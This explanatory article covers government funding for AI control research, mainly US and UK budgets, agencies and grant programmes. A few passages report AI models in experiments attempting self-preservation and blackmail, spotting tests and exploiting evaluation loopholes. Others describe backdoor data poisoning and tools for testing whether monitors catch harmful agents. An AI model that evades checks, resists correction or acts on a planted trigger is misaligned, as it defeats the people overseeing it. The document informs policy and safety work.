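# Public government funding for research on controlling advanced AI systems

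## What AI control research is and why governments pay for it

AI control research is the study of ways to limit the harm an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do even if it tries to act against its operators' wishes. It is one branch of AI safety research, which also covers designing systems that make no such attempt, studying how models work inside, and testing for dangerous abilities. The systems are general-purpose ones that can hold a conversation, write software or plan an experiment. Companies, universities and charities take part in the research. Governments pay for some of it through state institutes with their own researchers, through grant competitions, and through mission agencies, whose programme managers choose a technical goal and pay teams to reach it.

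### The main terms

Suppose a small firm hands its bookkeeping to an AI system. A *control* measure might let the system prepare payments but require a person to approve any above £500. This caps the loss on any one payment, whether the system misreads an invoice or deliberately sends money where it should not. *Alignment* research instead aims to build a system that does not try to act against its developers' and users' intentions. Told to reduce the pile of overdue invoices, a misaligned system might delete them rather than write to the customers as an aligned one would.

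DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a research plan by the US military's agency for high-risk projects, defines *interpretability* as the science of making the behaviour, decisions and impacts of AI systems understandable to humans. It would let the firm's accountant find out why the system marked one supplier as suspect. *Adversarial robustness* is the ability to keep working as intended under deliberate attack, for instance when a fraudster sends the firm a forged bill. *Capability testing* measures what a system can do, whether or not anyone wants it to. The firm might try the system on last year's accounts before trusting it with this year's, and a government laboratory might test whether the same model could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

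The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main forms of such tests. Benchmarks and model evaluations use standardised tasks so that testers can compare results. In red-teaming, people or programs act as adversaries and adapt their search for weaknesses to the system being tested. A red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low, because testers with little time or access often miss flaws.

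Control reduces the benefit of automation, which is one reason it needs research. If the firm lowers its limit from £500 to £5, staff must approve nearly everything and the automation saves them little. DARPA describes the same trade-off for military systems. It says checking every action beforehand would cause prohibitive delay, so researchers should look for ways to reserve immediate approval for high-stakes actions and check the rest afterwards or by sample.

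### Two meanings of "control"

Public funders do not all mean the same thing by "control". The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs an international grant fund called the Alignment Project. Although the fund's name mentions only alignment, AISI's *Our priority research areas* gives applicants two questions. The first, which is control in the narrow sense, is how to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger collective security, "even when they may attempt to carry out such actions". The second, which is alignment, is how to design systems that do not attempt such actions.

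DARPA uses "control" more loosely in AI Forge, a university research programme it developed with the US National Science Foundation (NSF). It applies the term to techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent", and in its announcement asks for evidence of "bounded, auditable, and reliable model behavior". Under this definition, control problems include a system misunderstanding an order or failing to notice the limits of its competence, even if it isn't trying to act against anyone. The British institute would classify much of this as alignment or ordinary reliability engineering.

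The two meanings still overlap. One of AI Forge's five control challenges concerns sandboxing, which means confining an agent to an environment where it can do little damage. For that challenge, DARPA assumes that the agent may not be trustworthy. A third meaning comes from systems engineering. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) uses "control" to mean monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where needed, whatever the cause of the problem.

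Adding up public spending on control by programme title leads to both undercounting and overcounting. A search for "control" would miss half the remit of the Alignment Project and would count all of AI Forge's control strand, including work on plain reliability. The narrow sense of the term is better for a budget line because it picks out a failure that ordinary engineering budgets do not already cover. An auditor can apply it to each project by asking whether the measure being studied would still limit the harm if the system were working against it.

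### Why AI agents made the question pressing

An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, software or other agents, with little human input between steps. The bookkeeping system becomes an agent when the firm stops asking it questions and lets it open the post, match the invoices and pay them. A chatbot's bad answer usually does harm only if a person acts on it, whereas an agent will have sent a bad payment before anyone reads the log.

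In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues report that deployment of AI agents increased sharply during 2025 and that the agents became more autonomous over the same period. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, the programming tasks that agents could reliably complete grew over roughly the same year from under ten minutes of a human programmer's time to about half an hour. Later models can complete much longer tasks. AI companies also now use AI for part of their own safety testing and oversight, so the people in charge may struggle to verify those checks.

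Meanwhile the tests became less informative. Bengio and colleagues found that models more often distinguish tests from real use, and that they exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. This strengthens the case for control in the narrow sense, because a limit on payments works the same way whether or not the tests were accurate. Researchers have also observed unwanted behaviour in controlled experiments, including attempted self-preservation and blackmail, according to the Singapore group. Because the experimenters set up specific circumstances, the results show that such behaviour can occur but give little indication of how often it would.

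### The case for public money

Once a research team publishes a good method for monitoring agents, every developer can use it without paying, which makes such knowledge hard to sell. Suppose a method costs £10 million to develop, would save each of five companies £3 million, and would spare the public £20 million in expected damage. The total benefit is £35 million, but no single company will spend £10 million to save £3 million. Together the five would save £15 million and could share the cost, but rivals often fail to organise this, and each does better if the other four pay.

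The £20 million is a separate problem from the copying. It would remain even if the inventor could charge every user, because the people who would suffer the damage are not customers and sign no contract. A developer has a strong reason to prevent an accident that stays inside one company, but it may bear only a small part of the loss from a failure that spreads through a payment network or a hospital system, and it will tend to spend on prevention in line with its own share of the loss.

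*Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025), a policy memo for the US government, lists three gaps this leaves: fundamental research on unexpected model behaviour, protection of AI infrastructure against hostile states, and failures that arise among many interacting agents, where nobody can say who is liable. DARPA makes a similar point about national security problems that bring no immediate commercial return. Both Kraprayoon and DARPA advocate the spending, and neither estimates the shortfall.

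Another reason for public funding is independence, since a company that tests its own product has an interest in the result. State institutes test some AI models, but they often depend on the companies' cooperation. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) therefore overstates the problem when it describes safety claims about AI systems as resting entirely on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they select. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, makes a comparison with cars, for which a US federal agency runs crash tests, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. Funding alone, however, does not secure access to unreleased AI models. A crash-test laboratory can get a car from a dealer, but a government team that wants to examine an unreleased model needs the company's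 consent or a law that compels the company to provide access.

### The case against

The companies have the models, the computing power, the records of how agents behave in use, and many of the specialists. They also have a reason to act, because customers leave products that fail them and courts may award damages. The Singapore Consensus describes concerns about reliability and security as a leading bottleneck to the adoption of agents, so a company that solves those problems stands to sell more. Kraprayoon accepts that companies have this incentive when failures would hurt their earnings. In the example above, if one of the five companies stood to save £12 million instead of £3 million, it would develop the method by itself, and a public grant of £10 million would pay for work that would have happened anyway. AI Forge's design supports part of the objection, because its university teams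 are due to use computing power and models from the leading companies.

A more awkward objection is that safety research can make AI more powerful. Scalable oversight, for example, studies how people or weaker systems could supervise stronger ones. A company that can supervise a stronger model can also train and sell one. Bengio and colleagues warn that such methods are not inherently uniquely valuable for safety, and that developers could use them to push abilities beyond what humans can reliably monitor. They also caution against "safetywashing", or using safety to justify work that brings no net gain in safety. The warning carries weight because it comes from people who want more public money for the field. A government that ignores it could end up funding work that makes AI harder to control.

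Governments may also choose badly. Officials know less than the companies about where the technology is going, and a programme is hard to close once it has staff and grantees. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Politics is another risk. The US government's AI testing centre hired a director in April 2026 and lost him within days, and his replacement stayed only a few months. ABC News reported that by November the centre had stopped publishing its research. Former officials said the administration had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the centre's findings could be altered or muted to suit the industry, while others thought closeness to the president might bring it prominence and money.

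These objections apply to some projects far more than others. The case for public money is weakest when a fix would make a product easier to sell, such as stopping an agent from booking the wrong flight. It is much stronger for containing rare, severe failures that would harm people outside the company, and for tests whose results a company might prefer not to publish. Control research can overlap with capabilities research whoever funds it, so a funder has to check for this in each proposal. The risk of political interference is mainly a reason to protect the publication of results, though the argument that public funding makes research more independent is much weaker in a state that cannot do so. Public funding is also not always separate from the industry. The UK AI Security Institute lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the backers of the Alignment Project.

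### From budget request to grant

In the United States, federal research money goes through several steps before it reaches a laboratory. The president sends Congress a *budget request*, which proposes spending but releases no money. An *authorisation* is a law that sets up a programme or allows it to continue, often with a spending limit. An *appropriation* is the law that provides the money, normally for a fiscal year beginning on 1 October. The agency then divides its appropriation among its activities, calls for proposals, reviews them and signs grant agreements. It pays out the money over the life of each grant.

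A hypothetical programme shows how much the figures can differ. Congress authorises up to $60 million a year, the president requests $40 million, and Congress appropriates $25 million. The agency keeps $10 million for its own staff and computing and commits the remaining $15 million to ten grants of $1.5 million, each paid in equal parts over three years, so researchers receive $5 million in the first year. Observers could truthfully describe the programme as worth $60 million, $25 million or $5 million, depending on whether they count the authorisation, the appropriation or the first year's grant payments.

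The stages also take time. Agencies start work on a request well over a year before the fiscal year opens, and if Congress misses its deadline, stopgap laws usually hold spending near the old level and block new programmes. Moving money that an agency already has is faster. Kraprayoon suggests that US agencies could shift 5 to 10 per cent of their existing AI research funds, and could start a research fellowship as a $5–10 million pilot instead of at the full $40 million a year. But programmes funded this way are less likely to survive a change of staff than those with their own authorisation and appropriation.

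Britain has no regular equivalent of the authorisation stage. The Treasury sets departmental budgets for several years in a spending review, Parliament votes the money annually, and the science and technology department gives AISI its share. AISI's annual budget is about eight times the US centre's $10 million.

### From Bletchley to the renamed institutes

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The governments present declared that particular safety risks arise at the "frontier" of AI, meaning its most capable models, and named issues of control among those risks. They also commissioned the work that became the *International AI Safety Report*. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute that month. Summits followed in Seoul in May 2024 and Paris in February 2025.

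Both institutes then dropped "safety" from their names. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the US Commerce Department turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. Control research stayed on the agenda, though. America's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a DARPA-led programme on interpretability, control and robustness, and DARPA published the research challenges for AI Forge in June 2026.

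The latest change of name followed a presidential order in September (Talking Points Memo, *Trump's Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The federal government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", although some experts call the term more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, 2026). That autumn CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 24 November its parent agency, NIST, invited public comment on a draft about measuring how much more people can do with AI's help (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). Anyone tracing the US centre's money since 2023 has to search under three names, and the second, CAISI, is also the abbreviation for the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

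## Finding out what the United States spends

The US federal budget has no line for AI control research. The closest item is funding for the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, now called CAISSI, for which Congress allowed up to $10 million in fiscal 2026, the year that ended on 30 September 2026. Much of the centre's work is testing and standards rather than control, and other agencies fund control research under broader titles. An official or auditor therefore has to add up a national figure from several documents, noting whether each sum is a request, an authorisation or an appropriation.

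For the centre alone, at least six figures are in circulation:

| Amount | Fiscal years | What it is | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | 2026 | Appropriation | Year over; a stopgap law continues spending |
| $10 million in total | 2025–2026 | Loan from a federal technology fund | Loan period over |
| $27 million | 2027 | President's request | Congress has not decided |
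| $20 million a year | 2027–2032 | Proposed authorisation | Approved in committee in June |
| $100 million a year | 2027–2032 | Amendment to that authorisation | Offered and withdrawn |
| $100 million a year | 2027–2029 | Authorisation in a discussion draft | Not law |

### What the centre had in 2026

President Trump signed the 2026 appropriations act on 23 January 2026, nearly four months into the fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*. The act's text, in the Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026), provides a single sum of $1,249,239,000 for research at NIST, the centre's parent agency. About $405 million of that is for local projects chosen by members of Congress. Nothing under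 the research heading mentions AI or the centre.

The appropriations committees set out this division in an explanatory statement issued with the act. Under the passage quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, NIST is to spend "no less than $55,000,000" on AI research and measurement science, and "up to $10,000,000" is for expanding that work through the centre. Section 4 of the act gives the statement the same effect as one from a House–Senate conference committee. Agencies normally follow such statements, although they are less binding than the act itself.

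The wording sets a minimum of $55 million for AI as a whole and a maximum of $10 million for the centre. NIST could have given the centre $4 million, spent $51 million on other AI work and still complied. The agency's next budget document is where a reader has to look for what the centre actually received. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* puts the AI total for 2026 at $56 million and the centre's existing base at $11 million. The total is consistent with the minimum, but the base is harder to reconcile with the maximum, and an auditor should ask NIST where the extra $1 million came from.

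The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, reports that the centre also received a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. Adding half the loan to the appropriation gives the $15 million that IFP calls the centre's operating budget. NIST's accounts for 2025 show $4.3 million from the General Services Administration, which manages the fund. If that was the first part of the loan, $5.7 million remained for 2026, and the centre had closer to $16 million that year.

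The loan was for testing models for abilities with both civilian and military uses and for helping federal agencies adopt AI securely, a narrower purpose than the centre has now. It was also a one-time loan, so if the appropriation stays at $10 million, the centre's resources will fall by about a third in 2027 without Congress voting for a cut. The auditor should also find out whether the centre has to repay the loan from later appropriations.

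### What the president requested for 2027

In April 2026 the president asked Congress for $27 million for the centre, the $11 million base plus $16 million of new money. This was the only programme increase in a request that would have cut NIST's total budget by more than half. NIST planned to spend $11 million of the new money on rapid testing of American and foreign AI systems. The other $5 million would pay for research on frontier models and published evaluations of them.

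The tables behind NIST's request list 34 new posts, including five for AI research scientists, five for evaluation scientists and two for specialists in offensive cyber operations. Salaries would take $3.7 million in the first year, when NIST expected the equivalent of 25 full-time staff. Research contracts would take about $3 million and grants only $829,000, so even if Congress approved the full request, little of the money would reach university researchers seeking grants for control research. NIST also promised to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027, compared with four without the increase. That target now looks hard to meet because the centre has stopped publishing its work.

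Two NIST officials, Gates and Szakal (2026), showed the centre growing from $11 million to $28 million in *NIST Budget Update*, rather than to the $27 million in the budget submission. They appear to have counted the entire $17 million rise in NIST's AI budget as the centre's, although $947,000 of it was an inflation adjustment for all the AI work. The budget submission's figure is safer to quote, and *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), the House Science Committee's background paper for a July hearing, also uses it.

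### What Congress has done so far

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for H.R. 9363, a bill that would write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, $7 million less than the president requested for 2027. The committee can authorise spending but not appropriate it.

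Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, called that amount "insufficient" for the centre's duties under the bill. He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew it, conceding that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, favoured a higher figure but did not want the funding question to endanger the bill. The bill allows but does not require the commerce secretary to conduct a study that would recommend an amount, according to the House Science Committee (2026). In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also supported giving the centre more resources, FedScoop reported.

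The other $100 million figure comes from a discussion draft of a broader federal AI law. Tech Jacks Solutions, which writes for corporate compliance teams, says the draft would authorise that amount for three years. Other bills on AI standards include the U.S. Senate's *S. 3952* (2026) and the U.S. Congress' *American Leadership in AI Act*, which has a section on the centre. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

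The money depends on the spending bills. Excluding local projects, the House bill for 2027 would cut funding for NIST's laboratories by 14 per cent, from $843.9 million in 2026 to $725.4 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own bill on 12 November. The accompanying *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST and NSF in general terms.

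A laboratory total doesn't specify the centre's share. Judging by the 2026 precedent, that number may appear under NIST in the explanatory text of each bill, even if the bill itself gives only a lump sum. The increase would be hard to fit within the laboratory total. If Congress adopted the House figure and also gave NIST the full $73 million the president wants for AI, the agency's other laboratory programmes would have to shrink from about $788 million to $652 million, or by 17 per cent.

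Neither chamber's bill is law. The government is running on a stopgap that expires on 11 December 2026, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. For the 72 days from 1 October to that date, the centre would have about $2 million at a rate of $10 million a year, compared with $5.3 million at the requested rate. It cannot safely hire 34 people based only on a request, and every extension of the stopgap leaves it less time to use an increase.

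### The $55 million that is not all for safety

*NIST Secures $55 Million for AI Standards and Safety Research* (Almeida, 2026) gives the popular account of the 2026 appropriation. It divides the money into $10 million for the centre and $45 million for AI research programmes, though its headline makes the whole amount sound like safety money. It also calls the centre new, although the centre dates from 2023.

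That division is sound, but the $45 million comes from subtracting the explanatory statement's maximum of $10 million from its minimum of $55 million. NIST's own figures give the same result, because $56 million less the centre's $11 million is also $45 million. The 2027 request would leave this part almost unchanged at about $46 million, so nearly all the growth would go to the centre.

NIST uses its wider AI budget to develop ways of measuring how well AI systems perform and how reliable and secure they are. Some of this work helps control research, because a government needs a sound way to measure a monitoring system's error rate to know whether it catches misbehaving agents. Such work could reasonably be included in a table of related spending. But the agency also pays for AI projects with quite different aims. In December 2025 it announced $20 million for two centres run with MITRE,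 a non-profit research organisation. One is meant to speed up the use of AI in manufacturing and the other to protect critical infrastructure from cyberattack, according to King & Spalding's *NIST Establishes AI Centers to Advance U.S. Manufacturing Productivity* (2026).

A coalition of advocacy groups, companies and universities described the sum more carefully in an April 2026 letter asking House appropriators for an increase. The letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), refers to $55 million for "AI research and measurement science efforts", including $10 million for the centre. An auditor should also record the two amounts separately. Even the $10 million is an upper limit for control research, since it also covers standards and tests of what models can do.

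### NSF, defence, intelligence and energy

NSF is the main federal source of university grants in computer science, and its figures are much larger. The president's 2027 request includes $655.2 million for AI across the agency, which the House Science Committee's hearing paper describes as a decrease from the 2025 plan. The paper doesn't list a separate amount for safety or control, and the total could fund research on containing agents as well as unrelated work, such as using AI to classify galaxies. Spending on Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, an NSF grant programme, is easier to count because safety was the programme's stated purpose.

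The president's request for all of NSF was $3.96 billion, down from an appropriation of $8.75 billion in 2026. Congress seems unlikely to accept such a cut. The House bill has $7 billion and the Senate bill about $8.83 billion, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation. The final amount matters to control researchers who apply to NSF's general competitions, because NSF estimated that the share of proposals it funds would fall from 18 per cent to 7 per cent under the request.

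NSF's budget also contains $30 million for the National AI Research Resource in 2026. This pilot programme, which began in 2024, gives academic researchers and students access to computing power, data and software that they could not afford alone. The House Science Committee voted 29–0 in June 2026 to make it permanent in law. Obernolte, who also sponsored this bill, argued that without such a resource, advanced AI research might take place only inside large companies. Control experiments need a lot of computing, so the programme could help the field considerably. But the $30 million supports all kinds of AI research, so a spending table should list it as shared infrastructure and count towards control only the computing time that control projects use.

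The auditor has to search differently for each of the three remaining agencies. The defence budget volumes describe DARPA's spending by programme. AI Forge covers more than control, so the auditor has to separate its cost by project and check whether DARPA and NSF both report the same grant. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, is part of an intelligence budget that the government publishes only as a total. Contract announcements may reveal the cost of a particular IARPA programme, but an outsider cannot check that the list is complete. The Energy Department runs the national laboratories, whose staff may test AI models as part of larger projects in nuclear security or computing. If the auditor finds no figure for any of these agencies, the table should say "not established", because a zero would mean that the agency spends nothing.

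### Set beside the Genesis Mission

The federal government spends far more on using AI than on controlling it. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is an Energy Department project to connect the country's supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data through AI. It aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade. Commitments to the mission total more than $5 billion, or 500 times the centre's appropriation for 2026.

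That ratio needs care because a commitment is not a stage of the federal budget. It might cover several years, or include money Congress has yet to provide and contributions from outside partners. The Energy Department signed agreements with 24 companies, universities and charities in December 2025. The House Science Committee's paper identifies two sums already in law, $150 million to prepare scientific data for AI and $115 million for the nuclear weapons agency to speed up its work with AI. Congress approved both in July 2025, four months before the mission existed. Together they are about 26 times the centre's $10 million, but they are one-off amounts and the centre's is annual.

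The comparison is fair evidence of priorities. It is much weaker evidence of what control research should cost, since supercomputers are expensive and a small team can do useful work on monitoring agents. Some of the mission's money may also go to safety. For example, a project to secure the AI systems in a nuclear laboratory could qualify on closer examination.

### Mistakes in reading US figures

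An agency needs an appropriation before it can spend money, though people often mistake an authorisation for funding. Tech Jacks Solutions writes that the $100 million authorised in the discussion draft would turn the centre into "a funded mandate", but the centre would still need an appropriation. The two amounts can differ widely. A 2022 law authorised $18.9 billion for NSF in 2027, but the president requested about a fifth of that, and even the Senate's more generous bill would provide less than half.

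Another mistake is to confuse the money an agency receives with the money it commits. In 2025 NIST received $51 million for AI but committed only $38.2 million through contracts, grants and other obligations. Its research appropriation does not expire, so it could carry money forward, and for 2026 it planned $70 million of obligations with a new appropriation of $56 million. Planned obligations for 2026 were therefore 83 per cent higher than obligations in 2025, although the appropriation had risen by only 10 per cent. Appropriations better show what Congress wanted, while obligations better show what the agency managed to do. A table should never mix the two, because it would then count the money left over from 2025 twice.

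Agency totals can also be misleading. NIST's overall budget rose by 60 per cent in 2026, from $1.16 billion to $1.85 billion, but nearly all the increase went to local projects and buildings. Slides from NIST (2026) show that the research account, excluding local projects, fell by $13.25 million.

The centre's budget may not show all the support it receives. IFP suggests that other agencies could lend it staff without charge, or buy tests from it. Lent staff would stay on their home agency's payroll, so they would be easy to miss. Payments for tests could appear twice, in the buyer's accounts and in the centre's.

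A hypothetical audit shows how much these corrections can change a figure. The auditor starts with the headline figure of $55 million for 2026, subtracts the $45 million for general AI research, and adds half of the technology loan, $5 million, which brings the centre's resources to $15 million. The auditor then tests each of the centre's projects against the narrow sense of control. In this example, tests of dangerous abilities account for $9 million, standards and administration for $3 million, and projects that meet the narrow definition for the remaining $3 million, about one-eighteenth of the headline figure. If the auditor's government also counts tests of dangerous abilities as control research, the total is $12 million. The auditor should note in the table which definition the figure uses.

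## Finding out what the United Kingdom spends

The UK publishes an annual budget figure for AISI, so its funding is easier to find than the American centre's. AISI had £66 million in the financial year 2025/26, which ended in March, with £60 million planned for each of the next four years. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million but did not state how many years it would cover. Only part of this money goes to control research, because AISI also tests models and studies how criminals might misuse them. The published plans do not break down its budget by activity.

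### From the taskforce to a four-year plan

In April 2023 the government announced an initial £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce to help Britain build and adopt advanced AI as well as make it safe. The taskforce soon concentrated on risk, and in November it became the AI Safety Institute. The government said it would fund the institute at its 2024/25 level every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money. A spending table should not present the original £100 million as an annual budget or as purely safety funding.

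The Spending Review of June 2025 replaced that conditional promise with a specific amount. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported £240 million for AISI, as part of £2 billion for the government's plan to expand the AI industry and the use of AI in public services. That October, the institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), reported that it had set aside £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30 "to maintain current operations" (DSIT, 2025).

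This was a cut of 9 per cent from 2025/26, while DSIT's total research budget was due to grow faster than prices. With inflation at 2 per cent a year, £60 million in 2029/30 would be worth £56.5 million in 2026/27 prices. Until October 2026, Britain therefore planned to let its institute's funding shrink slowly in real terms.

The same £240 million appears in the Spending Review, in DSIT's research plans and in a DSIT press release, so anyone adding up the announcements could count it three times and get £720 million. DSIT describes its figures as a guide, because it may move money between years or away from programmes that underspend. To find out what AISI spent, an auditor needs the *outturn*, the British term for spending recorded after the year has ended.

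### The extra £120 million

In *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, HM Treasury promised AISI "an additional £120 million" for testing new systems, research and technical standards. Four days later the chancellor, John Healey, included the same £120 million in the Budget, as Koopman reported in *Budget 2026* (2026).

HM Treasury gave no period for the money. It did describe another item in the announcement, a study of AI's effect on jobs, as £10 million "per year", which suggests that the £120 million is a total. AISI's annual budget depends heavily on how the government spreads it:

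| If the £120 million covers | Extra per year | AISI's budget per year |
|---|---|---|
| One year | £120 million | £180 million |
| Two years | £60 million | £120 million |
| Three years | £40 million | £100 million |
| Four years | £30 million | £90 million |

Three years is a reasonable guess, because the existing plan has three years left after March 2027, but the next spending review, due in 2027, could change the plan. A firmer figure is AISI's planned total for the four years to March 2030, which rises from £240 million to £360 million if all the new money falls within that period.

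The policy decisions chapter of HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) is a good place for an auditor to start looking for the annual amounts. Any of the money meant for the current year should also affect the Supplementary Estimate, the revised funding request that each department sends to Parliament late in the financial year.

### What Parliament votes on

MPs do not vote on AISI's budget separately. In the memorandum explaining its request for 2026/27, DSIT (2026) puts AI under the heading "Support for the Digital, Broadcasting and Media Sectors", together with broadband and two regulators. Under that heading, DSIT requested £147.8 million for day-to-day spending and £451.1 million for capital. DSIT counts research and development as capital, so the capital sum probably includes most of AISI's money, even the money that pays salaries.

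The heading is also a poor guide to trends. Its capital budget rose by 89 per cent in 2026/27, mainly because the government was buying more computing power for researchers and investing in British AI companies. But AISI's planned budget fell by £6 million that year.

The department may also be changing. By October 2026, the AI minister's speeches carried the name of a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Before comparing 2026/27 with earlier years, an auditor should confirm which department's accounts will include AISI.

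### The rest of the October package

News reports gave the whole AI package as more than £600 million before the Budget and more than £700 million after it. Much of that supports British technology companies. The security items come to £479 million, and AISI's share is a quarter:

| Item | Amount | Purpose | Research on controlling AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | £120 million | Testing, research and standards | In part |
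| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | Detecting biological threats and preparing medical countermeasures | No |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure | No |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Using AI agents in cyber defence | No |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Detecting rogue AI agents and responding to incidents | Possibly, in part |
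| Cyber security in public services | £24 million | Protecting hospitals, schools and councils | No |

The £130 million in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) combines funding for the Cyber Shield and the vulnerability centre. Both use AI to defend against human attackers. The biosecurity money protects people from disease, whether or not AI helped cause it. None of this is control research, though a government may have good reasons to fund it.

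The National Agentic Security Unit is harder to classify. According to Koopman, its task is to detect and respond to AI systems that operate outside their intended controls, which is very close to the narrow meaning of control. But responding to incidents is a service rather than research, so only the part of the unit's £40 million that pays for developing new methods of detection or containment belongs in a research total.

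OpenAI and Anthropic will also give the biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. These credits are not public spending, and their value depends on the prices the companies set.

### What AISI does with its budget

AISI had more than 100 technical staff by March 2026 and had tested over 30 of the most advanced models, according to DSIT's annual report (2026). It had also secured access agreements with the main developers. The AI Security Institute's August 2026 recruitment notice, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, calls AISI the "world's largest and best-funded team" working on advanced AI risks, though an advertisement is weak evidence for such a ranking. The notice also identifies an internal team that studies what AI systems can do in hacking and when acting on their own.

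Some of AISI's research is hard to place under a single heading. A minister's written answer from June 2026 gave two examples (UK Parliament, 2026). In one project, AISI ran the largest red-teaming study of AI agents to date and identified tens of thousands of vulnerabilities in sectors including finance and healthcare. This is mostly adversarial robustness research, since the usual worry is that an outsider will hijack the agent. The other project examined backdoor data poisoning, in which someone plants examples in a model's training data so that the model misbehaves when it encounters a particular trigger. A poisoned model can act against its operators without warning, so methods for containing one would count as control research, but a study of how easily the poisoning works would not.

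AISI also has researchers who work directly on control. With Redwood Research, an American non-profit, they built ControlArena, free software for testing whether a monitoring method catches an agent that is trying to do harm. Inspect, the institute's free software for testing AI models, has a much wider use. DSIT calls it an international reference point, and control researchers are among those who benefit from it.

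Because AISI's budget is published as one total, an auditor has to estimate spending on control category by category. In a hypothetical year, AISI spends £60 million, with £5 million going to outside grants, £25 million to computing and £30 million to staff and everything else. A fifth of its technical staff work on control, and a fifth of the grant money funds control research. If the auditor allocates a fifth of every category to control, the estimate is £12 million.

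Suppose usage records show that control projects used only £2 million of the computing, because testing new models used most of it. The total would then fall to £9 million. Records of the number of staff in each team and the computing time each project used would therefore answer most of the question. AISI could publish both without revealing anything sensitive about a model.

### The small grants

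The Systemic AI Safety Grants, which opened in October 2024, offered 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 each, at most £4 million in total. The programme covered risks that appear when AI spreads through a system such as healthcare or finance. A project on how banks could halt a malfunctioning trading agent might count as control research under the narrow test, but one on deepfakes would not. AISI ran the programme with bodies within UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, so an auditor should check that the same grants do not appear in both organisations' accounts.

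The Challenge Fund followed in 2025, with £5 million for grants of £50,000 to £200,000, enough for 25 to 100 projects. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, said in SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* that its aims included "ensuring human oversight over autonomous systems" as well as protection against misuse. The fund was therefore more relevant to control than the earlier programme, though how much more depends on which projects it funded.

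Grants of this size suit a first test of an idea. If a university researcher costs £100,000 a year including overheads, the largest grant pays for one person for two years and leaves nothing for computing.

The AI Security Institute reports more than £15 million in grant funding. This figure is best read as a minimum, because the Alignment Project alone opened with more than £15 million in 2025, and the two small programmes account for at most £9 million. An auditor should exclude contributions by the Alignment Project's outside backers from British public spending.

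### Why Britain built a larger institute

British ministers have mostly presented AISI as necessary for economic growth. When Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, explained the institute's new name to Parliament, he described the government's plans for an AI industry and argued that none of it was possible "unless we can mitigate the risks that AI presents" (Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*). In 2026, HM Treasury similarly argued that better security would give investors confidence and encourage businesses to adopt AI. A finance ministry can accept this argument even if distant risks don't interest it much.

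Ministers also preferred expertise to new legislation. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would receive legal powers, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the government that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. An institute without legal powers has to persuade companies to share unreleased models, and it can offer them good researchers and useful test results in return. That probably helps explain the size of the budget, although ministers have not said so.

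The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave a historical version of the argument in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* in October 2026. Narayan (2026) explained that Parliament's early laws against child labour achieved little because the state could not enforce them until it created a factory inspectorate in 1833. The example supports spending on expert staff. It also supports a power of entry, which the factory inspectors had and AISI lacks, since they could enter a mill without the owner's consent.

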